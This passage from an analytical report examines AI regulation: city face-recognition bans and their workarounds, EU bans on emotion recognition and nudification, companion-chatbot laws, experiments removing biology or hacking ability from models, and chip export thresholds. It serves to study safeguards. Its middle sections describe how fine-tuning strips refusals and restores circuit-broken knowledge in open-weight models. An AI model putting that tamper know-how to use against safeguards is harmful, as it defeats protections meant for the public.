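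These wealthy or fast-growing countries had never accepted the American norm. Heninger's argument is therefore strongest where nearly every country with the necessary skills agrees, as on gene-edited children, and weak where one country acts alone. He concedes that AI research is easier to do remotely than most research and that a finished system can be sent abroad as software. He answers that most proposed rules target the expensive hardware needed for training, which the encryption programmers of the 1990s could do without.

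## Bans on single uses of AI

Several governments ban particular uses of AI but leave the rest of the technology legal. These bans restrict users and sellers more than researchers, so nobody has to move a laboratory abroad to escape them. A police officer who is barred from searching for a face can email the photograph to a colleague in the next town, where the search may be legal.

### Face matching by police

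Face recognition software converts a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists for other photographs, such as police booking photos, and returns the closest matches. The harms fall on passers-by who never agreed to a search and on people who resemble a suspect. Many studies have found the software less accurate on nonwhite faces, and police have arrested innocent people after trusting a match.

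In May 2019, San Francisco banned its city departments from using facial recognition. By January 2021, more than a dozen American cities had bans, and police were already describing loopholes in them, according to The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021).

Some companies also restricted themselves. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped its face recognition research and products, Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police (O'Reilly, *AI, Protests, and Justice*). Amazon later extended its pause indefinitely. But specialist suppliers such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI kept selling, and Clearview told the BBC in 2023 that it had run nearly a million searches for American police. That is the company's own figure, but even a much smaller one would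 mean that police could easily do without IBM, Amazon and Microsoft.

City bans on face recognition apply to the buyer, so police cannot get around them by changing supplier. Officers in San Francisco and Austin instead asked agencies outside the city to run searches for them (The Marshall Project, 2025). A 2024 Washington Post investigation found at least 13 such searches for Austin and five for San Francisco. San Francisco's ordinance already covered these requests, because it also forbids departments from using information obtained from face recognition, but nobody was enforcing it.

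Thirteen searches in almost four years is very few for a large police force, so the ban may have cut use in Austin sharply, but the count includes only searches that were documented. Few departments keep records of their searches, and some officers conceal them, according to Fortune (2025). Researchers therefore cannot make a before-and-after comparison like the ones economists made for scrubbers or wind permits.

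Virginia and New Orleans both loosened early bans on police use of face recognition in 2022. Virginia, which had banned local police from using it in 2021, allowed it again provided that the software was at least 98 per cent accurate for every demographic group in federal tests. This standard measures how the software performs on test photographs, not what officers do with a match. New Orleans let police search for suspects in violent crimes. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that a private non-profit group in the city had meanwhile been running face recognition on live video from its own cameras and sending alerts to officers' phones, which gave police the use of a system they had not bought or operated.

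A rule on police spending might miss trades that involve no money. Milwaukee's police, for example, considered exchanging 2.5 million booking photographs for search licences worth $24,000.

### Tracking people by their clothes

Veritone, an American company that also sells face recognition, offers police a tool called Track. It searches recorded video for people by body size, gender, hair, clothing and accessories, and can follow one person across several cameras. Veritone advertises it as working "without using biometric data", according to StateScoop. Laws on face recognition often apply only to biometric data, which usually means lasting features such as faces, gait and fingerprints.

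Bans on facial recognition seem to have influenced the design of Veritone's Track. In MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition bans* (2025), Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, described the idea behind the tool as "if we're not allowed to track people's faces, how do we assist" in finding criminals. He also gave another reason for it, that it works when a face is hidden or out of view. Police in places without a ban would want that too, so Veritone might have built Track anyway.

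Veritone's Track had 400 customers in 2025, including police departments and universities. The public sector accounted for only 6 per cent of Veritone's business. MIT Technology Review could not establish whether any police force was using Track where face matching was illegal.

Like the bluegrass that Scotts engineered without pest DNA, Track lacks the regulated attribute, in this case face matching, but keeps much of the hazard. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union noted that someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter is about as easy to follow as someone whose face the software can recognize. Police can also use Track to search footage that was useless for face matching, so it may extend surveillance to more people. It is probably less reliable for identifying someone by name, and a person can change coats. A city that objected mainly to false matches might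 therefore accept Track, but a city that objected to people being followed would have to ban tracking them by any feature.

### Emotion recognition at work

The EU's AI Act has prohibited eight practices since 2 February 2025. They include scoring citizens on their social behaviour, building face databases by indiscriminately copying photographs from the web, and most live face recognition by police in public places. The Act also bans selling or using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

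The definition leaves several similar products legal. The Commission's guidelines apply the emotion ban only to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so it doesn't cover software that judges an employee's mood from the wording of emails. Fatigue counts as a physical state, not an emotion, so employers may still monitor drivers for it. A call centre may analyse a customer's voice for anger, but not its own employee's voice on the same call. A vendor can probably comply by analysing only the customer's side, which makes the banned function easy to remove and equally easy to restore.

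Evidence of the effect of the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work is thin, partly because some companies had already dropped the technology. HireVue, which sells software for video job interviews, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing candidates' faces. Microsoft withdrew emotion detection from its face-analysis service in 2022, a year before the European Parliament proposed the ban. Both had faced criticism that facial expressions are a poor guide to feelings. Many experts think emotion detection does not work, so this case is a weak test of whether a ban can stop a product that does.

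The Act applies to providers who sell in the EU wherever they are based (amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026), so a foreign vendor gains nothing by staying abroad. The American encryption rules, by contrast, limited exports and rewarded foreign competitors. European companies may still export systems that the EU prohibits at home, which the digital-rights network EDRi (2026) criticises. The Act therefore protects Europeans without necessarily discouraging the development of these systems.

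### The ban on "nudification" apps

Some websites and apps turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. Users often get the first few images free by giving only an email address, as Koever (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*. Earlier in 2026, users of Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, generated thousands of such images, including some of minors.

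The EU added a ban to the AI Act in July 2026, and it began to apply on 2 December. It covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, made without explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider breaks the rule by selling or launching a system in either of two situations:

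- The system's purpose is to make such material.
- The system was not built for this, but its design makes such output foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and it lacks reasonable safeguards against it.

The second condition applies to general image generators. The regulation lets providers choose their method and lists options such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and monitoring for abuse. Safeguards must match the state of the art, so the standard should tighten as methods improve, much as aircraft noise limits did. Providers may still develop models that can make such images. A *deployer*, the Act's term for someone who uses a system professionally, breaks the rule only by using the system to make the banned material. Someone who makes such images privately is not covered by the Act, although criminal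 law may apply.

Mantzarlis (2026) found in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still reachable in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. Their main safeguard appeared to be a checkbox or warning asking users to confirm that they had consent. The investigators uploaded a photorealistic AI-generated picture to ten sites. None rejected it on content grounds, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

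The picture showed nobody real, so the results were not illegal. A site that checked for consent only when it recognised a real person would also have accepted it. No such check was visible, but an outsider cannot rule one out without uploading a photograph of a real person. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators will need either full access to how the sites process images or legal permission to test them with photographs that volunteers donate.

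First-day availability is only a baseline and cannot show what the ban will achieve. The incentives are less encouraging. The sites drew 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide, so blocking all EU visitors would cut their traffic by only about a sixth. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but small companies face the lower of the two, as Jarovsky notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). A small company with a turnover of €1 million therefore risks at most €70,000. Enforcement is also uneven. A week before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper enforcement framework, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

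Larger companies are easier for regulators to reach. On the first day of the ban, the European Commission sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, according to its announcement, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. A nudification site may lose more money from losing its search listing, advertising and hosting than from the fine. X blocked Grok from undressing real people after the international outcry, months before the EU adopted the ban. X lost little by removing the function because most people use Grok for other things, whereas a dedicated site has nothing else to sell.

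### Chatbots that act as companions

Twelve American states have passed laws on *companion chatbots*, which hold continuing, personal conversations with a user. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). More are likely, since there are nearly 100 chatbot bills in the states this year (Future of Privacy Forum, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, 2026).

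The laws mostly use a chatbot's imitation of a person to decide which products they cover, and then impose duties on the operators. They do not forbid the imitation itself, which is what users want. California's first law, in force since January 2026, covers systems that give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. Operators must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person could be misled, have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and remind minors at least every three hours to take a break.

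New York defines an AI companion as a system that remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about feelings and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters. A company could arguably avoid the definition by removing the unprompted questions, and a lonely teenager might become just as attached to the result. Definitions like this encourage companies to design products that fall just outside them, although a general duty towards minors would be harder to avoid.

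Newer laws target other attributes. In September 2026, California enacted child-protection laws that include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Session length is a proxy for dependence, but it doesn't distinguish homework help from confiding in the chatbot. In October, New York instead banned certain chatbot behaviours with children (ABC News, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

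Companies have changed their products only partly because of the laws. For children, the threat of damages probably prompted changes sooner than the statutes did. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025 and offered them tools for making stories instead. California's governor had signed the first law in October, but it did not require a change this large, and the company was already facing a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old user. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after it was sued by the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who took his own life after consulting ChatGPT. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes how the company later took part in negotiating that law.

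In February 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to minors. Its maker removed erotic conversation for all users, including adults. Many users were distressed, and within weeks the company restored the feature for those who had signed up before the change. It could withhold erotic conversation from new customers, but not from attached users who had come for it.

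### Regulating the task or the model

All these bans identify a task, which is simple when a product does only one. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue for continuing to regulate by task. Systems that screen job applicants, borrowers or tenants all make decisions about people, so regulators can apply common requirements such as non-discrimination. Evaluators can test such a system on past cases with known outcomes. But people can use a general-purpose model for children's stories, legal drafts or computer code. These uses have little in common except technical properties of the model, such as its size and training compute, which are easy to measure but poor proxies for most harms. Rules aimed at the model therefore tend to be broad and shallow, and Wang and colleagues recommend regulating uses and their impact instead.

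General models complicate these bans because they can perform banned tasks that nobody designed them for. An employer could give a chatbot screenshots of a video meeting and ask who looked resentful. The employer would be breaking the AI Act, but the chatbot's maker normally would not, because it did not sell the system for that purpose. An inspector looking for emotion-recognition software would find only an ordinary office subscription. San Francisco had a version of this problem in 2019, when officials realised that its ban covered the face-unlocking feature on employees' iPhones. The city amended the law to allow such devices.

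Bans on use work best when the user is an organisation with records, inspectors and a reputation, such as a bank or an employer, and badly when the users are millions of anonymous individuals. At least two of the nudification sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, a general-purpose family whose weights Alibaba publishes. In such cases it is more useful to regulate the site, its hosts and perhaps the model's developer. Wang and colleagues partly account for this by recommending that rules cover the whole chain of risk behind a use, including constraints outside the AI system.

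The EU's nudification rule is a workable compromise because it specifies the harmful output and makes the provider of a general-purpose system responsible only where that output is foreseeable and safeguards are inadequate. This approach suits nudification because an image can be recognised as a nude without knowing why someone requested it, although consent has to be checked separately. It suits emotion recognition less well, because "she seems annoyed" is a banned output in an office but an ordinary remark about a film. The rule is also harder to apply to open-weight models, because developers cannot fix copies of a model they have already published. The regulation requires only corrective measures that are reasonable given how the developer released the model. Whether developers can remove a capability before release is a separate technical question.

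### Which bans changed the products

| Rule | Who must comply | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| City bans on police face matching | City departments | Some searches moved to other agencies and private networks; Track offers a substitute |
| Companies' moratoria of 2020 | The companies themselves | Function stayed with other suppliers |
| EU ban on emotion recognition at work | Sellers, employers and schools | Cannot yet be judged; several variants remain legal |
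| EU nudification ban | Providers and professional users | Cannot yet be judged; Grok changed before the ban |
| Companion chatbot laws | Chatbot operators | Products for minors redirected, with lawsuits a likely larger cause |

Redirection is clearest where a company had a large legal business to protect and could drop the function without losing most of its customers. X and OpenAI fit that description better than a nudification site does. The American face recognition bans were weak for a different reason. Each applied only to one city's police, who could still find the software, the photographs and willing colleagues just outside the city.

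## Taking one dangerous capability out of an AI model

Banning a use of a model leaves the ability in place, and anyone who runs a private copy can still use it. Some developers have therefore tried to release models that lack one dangerous ability, such as hacking or expert help with biological weapons, but keep everything their customers want. This works only if the ability can be separated from general skill. Experiments suggest that facts about dangerous biology can be separated fairly well, at least in small models, but that hacking is much harder to separate.

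### Before training, after it or at the point of use

With *data filtering*, a developer leaves material on the dangerous subject out of the training data, so the model never learns it. The developer has to choose the filter before the most expensive stage of production, and correcting a mistake requires more training.

*Unlearning* methods try to remove knowledge from a finished model by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it a little further on a small set of chosen examples. In *circuit breaking*, one of the stronger methods, the developer fine-tunes the model until text on the forbidden subject produces scrambled signals inside the network, while the network handles other text as before.

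Blocking a dangerous ability at the point of use leaves it in the model. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests and runs separate programs that screen questions and answers. When British and American government institutes compared models' hacking ability in July 2026, they tested the American models without these system-level safeguards, which stay on in the public versions, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The American models' scores therefore show more hacking ability than an ordinary customer can get from them.

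Blocking mostly stops working once a company publishes the weights. People who download the model don't have to run the screening programs, and they can remove the refusals with a little fine-tuning. For open-weight models, a lasting limit on a capability has to be in the weights.

### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained several language models from scratch on different selections of the same data. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion *tokens*, or fragments of text. The first 500 billion came from a general web collection. The other 50 billion were used in *mid-training*, a stage in which developers add more specialised and instructive material.

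The filter had two steps. The first checked each document for technical terms that another language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific papers on biology relevant to weapons. About 92 per cent of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. In the second step, a small classifier trained on 198,184 labelled examples checked the rest and rejected those that seemed to concern the restricted subject. The whole process added less than 1 per cent to the computation that training required.

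The strictest version skipped the classifier and rejected every document with two of the terms, which removed 8.4 per cent of the web collection. Most of these documents were probably harmless. When the researchers set the classifier to reject only documents it rated more likely than not to be restricted, it removed 0.94 per cent.

The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public exam with four answers to each question. Its questions test harmless knowledge as a proxy for the dangerous kind. A model can score 46 per cent by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone, which left 868. They also used a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which the model never saw the four answers together and the researchers measured the probability it gave each one separately.

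| Training data | Restricted biology, multiple choice | Restricted biology, answers judged separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keyword filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keyword filter, plus the classifier in mid-training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | – |

Filtering hardly changed the last column, which averages four tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. On the multiple-choice exam, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above guessing, and the two filters removed between 42 and 50 per cent of that margin. In the harder version, the strict filter removed the whole margin above guessing.

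These margins are small, and the test was undemanding. The models were weak even for their size, because the researchers stopped training them once they scored above 50 per cent on the standard exam, and they were tested only on exam questions. The tests may also have missed the main drawback of filtering, because the researchers checked the models' knowledge of ordinary biology with school and college questions. They left out virology and medical genomics, which overlapped too much with the restricted subject, yet virologists and geneticists are the users most likely to notice a gap. For example, the restricted exam includes questions on viral vectors, which doctors use to deliver gene therapy.

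### How long the ignorance lasts

The filter's main advantage was that it was hard to undo. The researchers fine-tuned the models on the papers the filter was meant to exclude, for 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance at the end, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. In all but one comparison, the filtered models also resisted tampering better than models that relied on circuit breaking.

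Benign fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly restored the restricted knowledge in the circuit-broken models but not in the filtered ones. Evidently, circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge without deleting it. Jain and colleagues had earlier described fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath.

If a law set a maximum score on an exam of dangerous knowledge at the time of release, a filtered model and a circuit-broken model could both comply, but a customer's routine fine-tuning would restore the knowledge in only the circuit-broken one. To detect this, an inspector would have to fine-tune each model before testing it, and would still learn only how well it withstood the attacks tried.

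The attack took 17 hours on two specialised chips, which would cost about $100 at a few dollars per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run thousands. They put more hope in the scarcity of good training text, since the WMDP exams and collections of papers cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. That could stop a lone amateur, but a government laboratory has the experts and money to do it.

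Supplying the missing information is easier still. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a summary of the paper that contained each answer. With these summaries, filtered models did well, as did unfiltered ones. Circuit breaking prevented this because it interferes with how the network processes the subject. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking generally held up best. No model withstood an attacker who fine-tuned it and supplied the text.

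The researchers think a model that needs a search tool to find harmful information offers limited extra help, because a person could use the same tool. This is reasonable when one document contains the answer, but less convincing for an AI agent that can find and combine several hundred documents, which a novice could not do. Companies that keep their weights private could make use of this weakness, though, by withholding a subject from the model and giving vetted scientists a version connected to a library on it.

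The researchers also tried adding false biology to the training data, hoping to confuse an attacker. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the models' scores on the restricted exam, perhaps by making them more familiar with the subject's vocabulary.

A January 2026 study by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford supports the main result. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and filtered it from the training data of models spanning two orders of magnitude in size. Removing individual tokens worked better than removing whole documents because it kept more of the useful knowledge. Filtering also became more effective as models grew. The largest filtered models were about as good at medicine as unfiltered models trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. This trend is encouraging for developers of larger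 models, but it was found in small research models and may not continue up to the largest commercial ones.

Filtering training data has worked less well against bad behaviour than against knowledge. In 2025, two research groups removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from one of these groups and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning. They suspect that filtering works better against knowledge because answering a question about a virus takes specific facts that only a small share of documents contain, while a model needs no rare facts to be rude or to go along with a harmful request.

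### Removing hacking from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, tried something similar with hacking on a far larger model. It released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, in July 2026 and an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more computation spent on the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task.

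As that training grew, the model got better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Maier adds that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, though security tasks seem likely to teach hacking skills. For the public release, Moonshot removed security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

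The company measured the effect with its own test of recently disclosed flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel. For each task, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing with the program's usual defences switched on. A version that had kept the security material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 per cent. K3 had solved 33 per cent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

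The extra training with security material therefore added 57.5 points. Removing the material reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about 17 per cent, to 48 points.

That share depends somewhat on how one counts successes. Allowing three attempts pushes high scores towards 100 per cent, which hides differences between strong models. If the attempts were independent, a score of *s* would imply a success rate per attempt of 1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>1/3</sup>. The three versions would then succeed on about 54, 43 and 13 per cent of attempts, and the removal would have eliminated about 28 per cent of the gain. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again, so the true share probably lies between 17 and 28 per cent.

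Moonshot aimed only to avoid open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to the company, quoted in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), a news report. Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. A modest cut can meet Moonshot's standard, but the standard lets open models become steadily more dangerous as long as closed ones do so first. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports the British institute's finding that recent open models were about four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking tests, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

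The company may have had legal reasons too. Shortly before the release, the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting exports of AI tools that find vulnerabilities. Publishing a model's weights makes them available abroad, so these proposals could affect Chinese developers of open models.

### Does general coding skill explain the rest?

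Moonshot's test suggests that most hacking ability comes from general coding skill. Security flaws are programming errors with serious consequences, and most of what a model needs to exploit one is the ability to read a large program, work out what it does, test a guess and recover from a mistake.

On this reading, K3.1 Pro's small improvement at ordinary coding is puzzling. On the company's own test of long coding projects, its score rose only from 55.95 to 61.2 per cent, while its hacking score rose from 33 to 81. One explanation is that a small improvement in reliability can greatly increase the success rate of long attacks. Suppose that an attack takes 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes 36 per cent of attacks, while one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes 82 per cent. Irregular, a security company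 that tests AI models, also found in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) that K3 trailed the best closed models less in basic security knowledge than in keeping long operations going and recovering from setbacks.

But Moonshot's comparison does not isolate general skill. K3.1 Pro uses the same pretrained base as K3, and the company removed security material only from the later stages of training. The base had presumably learned from whatever hacking manuals, vulnerability reports and security forums were in the pretraining text, and general coding practice may have taught the model to use that knowledge. Ordinary programming data also includes many repairs to security flaws, which a filter can easily miss. The test therefore shows how much the later security material added, not how well a model could hack if it had never been trained on security material.

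K3 itself provides some evidence against the reading that general skill determines hacking ability. It scored close to the best American models on popular benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), but much worse on hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American institutes, included ExploitBench, a test of exploit development from Carnegie Mellon University. K3 scored 32.2 per cent, compared with an average of 76.2 for top American models, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). (Moonshot's figure of 33 per cent for K3 comes from a different test.) In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models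 reached step 28.5.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, might explain the gap. A model that learned by imitating American systems might learn their coding skills but little hacking, because those systems tend to refuse hacking requests. Alternatively, popular benchmarks may have overstated K3's ability. K3 also lagged in mathematics, which suggests a general weakness that easier tests had missed. If so, the hacking gap is weak evidence on whether hacking can be separated from other abilities.

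The most direct experiment to settle the matter would be to train two large models from scratch, removing security material from every stage of one model's training, including pretraining. If the filtered model hacked almost as well as the other, the ability would come mostly from general skill. A cheaper experiment would keep the security tasks but reduce general coding practice, then compare the loss in hacking ability with the loss from removing security tasks. Anyone who has K3.1 Pro's weights, which Moonshot promised to publish by 4 November, could also fine-tune the model on security material and measure how quickly it regains the missing 9.5 points. If it did so within hours, removing the material would have done little to limit the capability.

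### Why facts may be easier to remove than skills

The two experiments differ too much to give a clean comparison of biology and hacking. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data of small models from the start and tested their recall. Moonshot filtered the data of a very large model late in training and tested whether it could carry out a task. Still, the difference they suggest is plausible. A filter can remove a fact about a particular virus by finding the limited number of documents that contain it. But a model learns to reason about programs from almost all the code it sees, so removing that skill would mean removing the code.

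In terms of the earlier example of a firm choosing how to respond to a limit, *c* is small for removing the facts and very large for removing the skill, because coding is a large part of what customers want from Kimi. Moonshot could drop the security material cheaply because it kept the general coding tasks, but keeping those tasks also preserved most of the hacking ability.

Removing a dangerous capability from an AI model also hurts people who use it for defence, because finding a software flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect their own software, including old programs that rarely receive a security review. Filtering biology out of a model likewise hurts the virologists and gene therapists who need it. Restricting engine noise doesn't create this problem, because airline passengers don't want louder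 engines.

Filtering works well at stopping a model from reciting published facts that would help someone make a biological weapon. But a model can also help by working out why an experiment failed, which draws on the same reasoning as any other laboratory biology. Tests on a small model that only answers exam questions cannot show how much of that help filtering would prevent. As models get better at reasoning from general principles and from documents they are given, they will probably depend less on facts memorised in training, and filtering may protect less than it does now.

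### General research as another route

Even a model that had completely lost a dangerous ability could help someone threaten others. Patell and Guest (2026) make this argument about governments in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option they consider is guaranteeing that American systems lack certain capabilities, such as designing revolutionary weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks.

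The first difficulty is that these capabilities may emerge as a by-product of general improvement, so developers would have to keep suppressing them. Moonshot's experience with hacking fits this pattern. The larger difficulty is that a powerful AI would presumably be good at research of all kinds. A government could use it to develop new materials, sensors or manufacturing methods, which its own engineers could then turn into weapons. For example, a model with no knowledge of weapons might, without ever being asked about war, help to design a sensor for studying the ocean that a navy could then use to find a rival's missile submarines.

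A guarantee covering this route would have to extend to every technology the AI helped to create. Patell and Guest think such broad limits could be technically hard to impose and unacceptably harmful, because they might stop AI from assisting with valuable research that also has military uses. They mention proposals to enforce capability limits through the chips that run AI, but the necessary technology may take several years to develop, and it would also risk blocking general research.

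Rivals would also have trouble checking the guarantee, which is far harder to verify than an aircraft's speed. They would need confidence that the known American systems lacked the capability and that no secret system had it. The first is difficult to confirm if the developers want to protect their methods, and the second might require monitoring large amounts of computing power throughout the country.

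This argument is strongest for governments, which have laboratories, engineers and years to work. It is a much weaker objection to filtering as protection against a lone attacker who lacks expertise and needs someone to explain the last steps, because general research gives that person a slow and expensive route, if any. A filter can therefore be worthwhile against amateurs but nearly worthless as a promise between states, and people who disagree about its value may be thinking of different attackers.

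In one of Moonshot's internal tests, K3.1 Pro, whose hacking skills the company had trimmed, ran 167 rounds of work on a simulated human body to teach it to walk. Along the way it found and corrected 36 errors in the calculations for the shoulder muscles. Maier rightly treats this as an anecdote, but Patell and Guest are worried about exactly this ability to plan experiments, diagnose failures and correct someone else's model. Removing it would mean limiting the AI's general capability.

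## Numerical limits: AI chips, training compute and pretraining loss

Developers cannot yet cleanly remove most dangerous skills from a capable model, so governments and companies have also turned to quantities that an inspector can measure. These include the speed of an AI chip, the number of operations in a training run and how well a pretrained model predicts text. Each is a proxy for what the finished AI can do. A numerical limit also encourages companies to design products to the threshold, which can harm others, as the Japanese car market shows.

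### Cars that gained weight to pass a fuel test

Japan's fuel-economy rules give heavier cars an easier target. The targets fall in steps, so a car that gains a few kilograms can move into a class with a much easier target. The government wanted cars that burned less fuel, but a carmaker could comply by improving the engine or by adding weight. *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2018) studies such rules, in which compliance depends on a secondary attribute that the regulator is not trying to change.

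Suppose cars under 1,300 kilograms must travel 16 kilometres on a litre of petrol and heavier cars only 13. A car that weighs 1,280 kilograms and manages 14 kilometres fails. If its maker adds 20 kilograms of equipment, the car passes, although it now burns slightly more fuel.

Economists can detect this from sales data. The number of cars at each weight should vary smoothly without the rule, but with it there are fewer cars just below a step and more at the step itself, a pattern called *bunching*. Suppose that a smooth curve predicts 100 cars in each 10-kilogram band, but the three bands below the step hold 60 each and the band at the step holds 220. The 120 extra cars match the 120 missing ones. If the extra cars came in equal numbers from 10, 20 and 30 kilograms below the step, they gained 20 kilograms on average.

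E2e, a research group that studies energy efficiency, reports significant bunching in ten years of Japanese data that include two rule changes. In an early draft of their paper, Ito and Sallee found that 10 per cent of vehicles bunched at the weight steps. Heavier cars do more harm to other people, for instance in collisions. The draft estimated this extra harm at $1,525 per altered car, or $686 million a year, which implies about 450,000 altered cars a year.

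Weight-based targets can still have benefits, such as spreading the cost of compliance between makers of large and small cars. A target that declined smoothly with weight would remove the bunching, though carmakers would still gain a little from every added kilogram.

If passing a threshold is worth *G* to a maker and each unit of change costs *k*, the maker will alter any product within a distance *G*/*k* of the threshold. For example, if passing is worth $500 a car and each added kilogram costs $10, makers will add weight to cars within 50 kilograms of a weight step. If *k* is close to zero, makers can alter even products far from the threshold enough to pass.

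### Chips cut to fit the export rule

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China, to hold back Chinese military AI and supercomputing. It expected to refuse most applications. The rule covered chips that had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a rate of at least 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. The processing score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

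The data rate matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results. Nvidia's A100 chip met both conditions. It performed 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 4,992, and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it did the same with its next chip, cutting the H100's 900 gigabytes a second to 400 in the H800. Because the rule covered only chips that met both thresholds, Nvidia had to lower only one number, and it chose the one that mattered less to its customers.

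The lower bandwidth slowed training, but by a manageable amount. Suppose one training step takes 80 milliseconds of calculation and, at 900 gigabytes a second, 20 milliseconds of waiting for data. At 400 gigabytes a second, the wait grows to 45 milliseconds and the whole step from 100 to 125, so a Chinese laboratory would need a quarter more time or chips. Most of the extra time disappears if its programmers can make the chips calculate while data are in transit.

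DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication, and overlapped calculation with data transfer. The final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek valued at $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments. The chip restrictions may have redirected some of DeepSeek's research towards economical training, but laboratories with unrestricted chips also wanted to save computation, so it is hard to say how much.

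In October 2023 the Commerce Department stopped using the data rate. It kept the processing score and added *performance density*, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that buyers could not get around the limit by wiring together many small, dense chips. A chip now needed a licence if it reached certain combinations of the two. For a large chip of about 800 square millimetres, the lowest threshold was a score of 2,400. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368.

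| Chip | Processing score | Data rate to other chips (gigabytes a second) | Memory rate (terabytes a second) | Sold to China without a licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
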